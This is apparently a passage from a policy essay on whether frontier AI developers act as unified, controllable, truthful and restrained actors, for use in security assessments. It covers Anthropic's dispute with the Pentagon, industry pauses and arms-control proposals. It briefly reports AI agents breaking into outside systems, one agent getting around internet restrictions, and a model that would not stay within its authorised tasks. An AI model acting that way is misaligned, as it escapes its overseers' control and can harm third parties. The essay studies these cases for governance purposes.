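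American developers therefore only partly answer to their government. An assessor should not simply add a company's best model to the military strength of the United States. The low estimate should assume that the developer refuses some military uses and that replacing its model takes months. The high estimate should assume that the armed forces get everything they ask for.

### It knows and controls what it has built

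A company applying to build a bridge can state how long the bridge will be and how much weight it will carry, but an AI developer cannot fully predict what its model will do, even though it knows how it trained the model. This is partly why OpenAI's agents could break into outside systems without anyone at the company expecting it.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because later tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The decision is evidence that a developer can find a fault before the public is exposed to it, but also that one of the world's best-funded developers had done most of the work on a model before learning that it could not rely on it.

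In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the court cited. A developer can evidently influence a model's behaviour and correct it afterwards, but that does not mean it knows in advance what the model will refuse.

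In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on developers' choices, such as how carefully they train a model and how well they can see what happens inside it. Mowshowitz agrees that care solves most problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei only asserts that this will hold for much more powerful ones. The objection seems fair. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei himself warned in September that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months. He also reported that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which makes it harder for staff to understand their own product.

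Developers control access to the models on their servers, but an assessor cannot assume that they know how those models will behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists loss-of-control assessment and downstream impact assessment as separate research subjects, so an assessor has no settled method to borrow for either. Assessors should treat a new model more like an experiment than a finished product. They should list the behaviour that the developer cannot explain and include at least one scenario in which the model harms a foreign state without anyone having told it to.

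### It discloses truthfully and in time

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published information that a developer intent on hiding everything would have withheld. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack contains many details that embarrass the company, including the warnings its staff missed. Anthropic published a ledger of software flaws, which outsiders can use to challenge its figures.

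Delay is a bigger problem, as Australia's long wait for news of its breach showed. Much routine information is never disclosed. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says that companies publicly disclose very little about how they develop AI, and recommends that they report, among other things, how far they have automated their own research and what incidents this has caused.

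Developers' honesty can also be used against them. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a think tank close to Trump urged the appeals court not to rehear Anthropic's case and cited the company's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI. Developers who expect opponents to use their warnings in court may write fewer of them. American defence officials became more guarded for much the same reason when they had to write arms control statements in the 1970s.

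Developers can also gain from exaggerating, because describing a model as dangerously powerful may impress investors. Some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale. Alberto takes the essay at face value, and so far there is no strong evidence against doing so. But an assessor usually can't tell from a developer's description of its model whether the company has overstated or understated the danger.

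Overall, the assumption fails, mainly because disclosure comes too late. A law could help by stopping others from using a company's honest warnings in an assessment against it in contract disputes, while still punishing the company for statements it knew to be false. Outside evaluators based at the company would find some problems sooner, especially if they had a duty to report incidents directly to an authority.

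### It can be made to comply

The June export order shows how fast a government can stop a product, even when its legal power to do so is doubtful. A developer has few ways to resist because it runs its models on its own servers, in data centres it depends on.

Getting a developer to do something, which the deterrence theorist and economist Thomas Schelling called compellence, is harder than deterring it. Schelling, whose work shaped much of deterrence theory, thought this was usually true. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic from its contracts and still does not have the terms it wanted. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but its record share sale suggests it could bear the loss of one customer.

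The White House has also sought voluntary commitments. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it has no legal force. A company that misses one of the deadlines the signatories have since agreed faces only embarrassment and perhaps the fear of another letter from the Commerce Department.

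The assumption holds when the government of the developer's home country orders it to stop selling a product. It is much less safe when an order requires the developer's active help or comes from a foreign government, such as Australia's. An assessment should therefore lead to a decision that officials can enforce by stopping something. Where the assessment depends on what the developer knows, a legal duty to hand over specific records will work better than a general promise to cooperate.

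Even this power needs limits. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court found the Pentagon had skipped a procedure Anthropic was entitled to before being excluded, but treated the mistake as harmless. A developer could reasonably conclude that procedural rights in a future review law would protect it only if the law also specified what happens when officials ignore them.

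### It keeps to restraint when rivals do not

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This looks like strong evidence that developers give up restraint when they face competition.

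Six months later, though, Anthropic stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI did more, suspending the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks in August and delaying its largest planned run until 28 August. After one of its agents got around internet restrictions on 20 September, it also paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. None of these companies waited for its competitors to do the same.

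Most of these pauses followed a company's own accidents or faults. A developer that cannot trust its model has a commercial reason to repair it, so pausing may cost less than going ahead. Giving up a lead while everything is working is different, and none of the 2026 pauses was clearly an example of it.

Amodei asked for this harder kind of restraint in his September essay. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He also wants developers in democracies to adopt common standards and limits, in addition to admitting outside evaluators as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do. An agreement that includes authoritarian governments would follow. The common limits would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United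 States and its allies.

Companies responded more warmly than governments to the Anthropic CEO's proposal to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the goal, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would leave developers with abilities that nobody else had, which might be worse for the balance of power within a country than an early release. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

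Anthropic says it stays at the frontier to show other companies that responsible development can succeed. Mowshowitz accepts that they copy some of its practices, but he argues that staying there also encourages them to race, and that Anthropic's example is not nearly good enough to make up for this. Neither side can show what the other companies would have done if Anthropic had stayed behind.

Restraint also becomes harder as more companies reach the frontier. In the example from OpenAI's 2026 study, a country does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its single rival will too. Suppose instead that there are five developers, that the payoffs stay the same, and that restraint works only if all five hold back. If each of the other four holds back independently with probability q, then restraint is better only when

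q⁴ > 1/9, so q > 0.58

Each developer would need to be at least 58 per cent confident in each of the others, instead of 11 per cent confident in one. The choices are not really independent, since Altman matched Amodei's commitment almost at once. This makes agreement easier than the calculation suggests, but it also means that one defection could lead the others to defect.

Developers keep to short pauses when their own models misbehave, but they can't be assumed to keep to lasting restraint that gives away an advantage. An assessor should assume that a voluntary pause will last weeks, and should record the conditions attached to any pledge the assessment relies on. If the developer changes the pledge, as Anthropic did, the assessment needs revising.

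### Chinese developers, open models and larger firms

These verdicts mostly rest on the record of two independent American companies. They change for other kinds of developer.

| Assumption | Chinese developers | Publishers of open models | Companies inside a larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one decision | In part; outsiders see little of their internal disputes | Only until publication; then every user decides | Weaker, as the laboratory and its parent may disagree |
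| Weighs costs | In part; they also depend on political favour | In part; users cause most of the harm | Stronger, as the parent has more to lose |
| Answers to a state | Mostly holds | The publisher may, but foreign users do not | In part |
| Knows and controls its product | Fails | Fails, and publication makes it permanent | Fails |
| Discloses truthfully and in time | Too little evidence | Outsiders can examine the model but not its use | Too little evidence of a difference |
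| Can be made to comply | Holds at home | Fails after publication | Holds for orders to stop |
| Keeps to restraint | Too little evidence | One publisher can end everyone's restraint | Fails for lasting restraint |

Chinese developers, who must file their public services with the state, would find it hard to refuse the army as openly as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. But the state does not necessarily control every decision they make. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can be used to attack Chinese software as easily as American software. Outsiders do not know whether officials approved this, failed to notice or did not mind.

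Many Chinese developers also publish open models, so they belong in two columns of the table. The Chinese government could stop Z.ai from releasing its next model, but neither the government nor Z.ai can recall the last one. An assessor should focus less on whether such a company will keep its promises after release and more on who can delay publication.

Whether a risky release is worthwhile for a developer can depend on the size of its parent company. In the earlier example, a developer worth $100 billion gained from a release that was bad for society. If the developer belonged to a firm worth $3 trillion that had to pay for all the damage, the expected loss would be 1 per cent of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, which is more than the $5 billion profit from the release. The parent's size has this effect only if the law makes the parent pay, and companies often set up subsidiaries to limit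 such claims.

A developer's parent company has interests of its own. Hassabis may favour slower progress, but Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also sells advertising, cloud computing and phones. An assessor should ask who in the parent company can overrule the laboratory. The same applies to xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX's government contracts give the US government more leverage over xAI and give SpaceX more reason to please the Pentagon.

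### Powers in their own right, or parts of a state

Analysts disagree about whether to treat developers as separate actors. The Asilomar process treats them as separate. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, launched the process in April 2026 with a conference of more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) call frontier laboratories powerful actors that can alter global security faster than states can write rules. They think states have lost some of their primacy over such technologies and are unlikely to regain it.

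The conference's secretariat then published seven principles, set out in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Under these principles, AI must protect human survival, and people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rules for AI must strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability, and include the whole world. Those who use AI to monitor weapons programmes must do so responsibly. AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

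Under the remaining principle, developers are "geopolitical actors whose choices can affect global security" and should assess new capabilities before release, including how these might change anyone's incentives to use or acquire weapons. This is close to the stability part of a security and stability assessment, though it covers only nuclear and biological weapons.

The process has no power over anyone, but Shaw and colleagues report that several leading companies and some states support continuing it. A second conference will follow in April 2027. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* explains that the organisers want a permanent forum in which developers and security experts decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny. Treaties are currently poorly placed to do this work. The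 last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February. Negotiators at this year's nuclear nonproliferation conference deleted all mention of AI from the draft, and the conference then failed to agree on a final document.

Giving developers a seat could also give them influence without responsibility. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, objects that AI companies do not answer to existing arms control bodies. Anthropic, for example, advertised for its own policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives. Having such a person is better than not having one, but a state that joins the chemical weapons treaty must accept inspectors it does not employ.

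Other analysts leave the companies out. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the United States and China as single actors when he estimates whether threats of sabotage would slow the race to superintelligence. He considers this somewhat accurate for China. He admits that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States, but he expects the government to get more involved if China starts attacking AI projects. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, also start from states, which they think invest in AI because it can greatly increase their power.

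The simplification affects the results. Delaney estimates the chance that sabotage threats would work at about 25 per cent by multiplying 70, 60 and 60 per cent. The last figure is the chance that the United States would back down. If there were also only an 80 per cent chance that its government could make the companies stop, the total would fall to about 20 per cent. This change is small compared with the uncertainty in his other figures, so his model seems good enough for a crisis on that scale. It would mislead an assessor studying an ordinary release, because there the companies choose the customers, the terms and usually the date.

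Others expect the difference to disappear. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Events in 2026 support him a little, though the government has done much less than take control. American officials have restricted models, helped choose customers and gained early access to new systems, but they did so through letters, requests and voluntary schemes. Trump has also rejected the idea of slowing the companies down.

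If a government took over a developer, it would be safer to assume that the laboratory answers to a state and follows its orders. But its staff would not understand their models any better. The public would probably learn less about accidents, and rivals would have good reason to regard every new model as a military programme. An assessment written for a private company would be out of date, even if the model and its customers had not changed.
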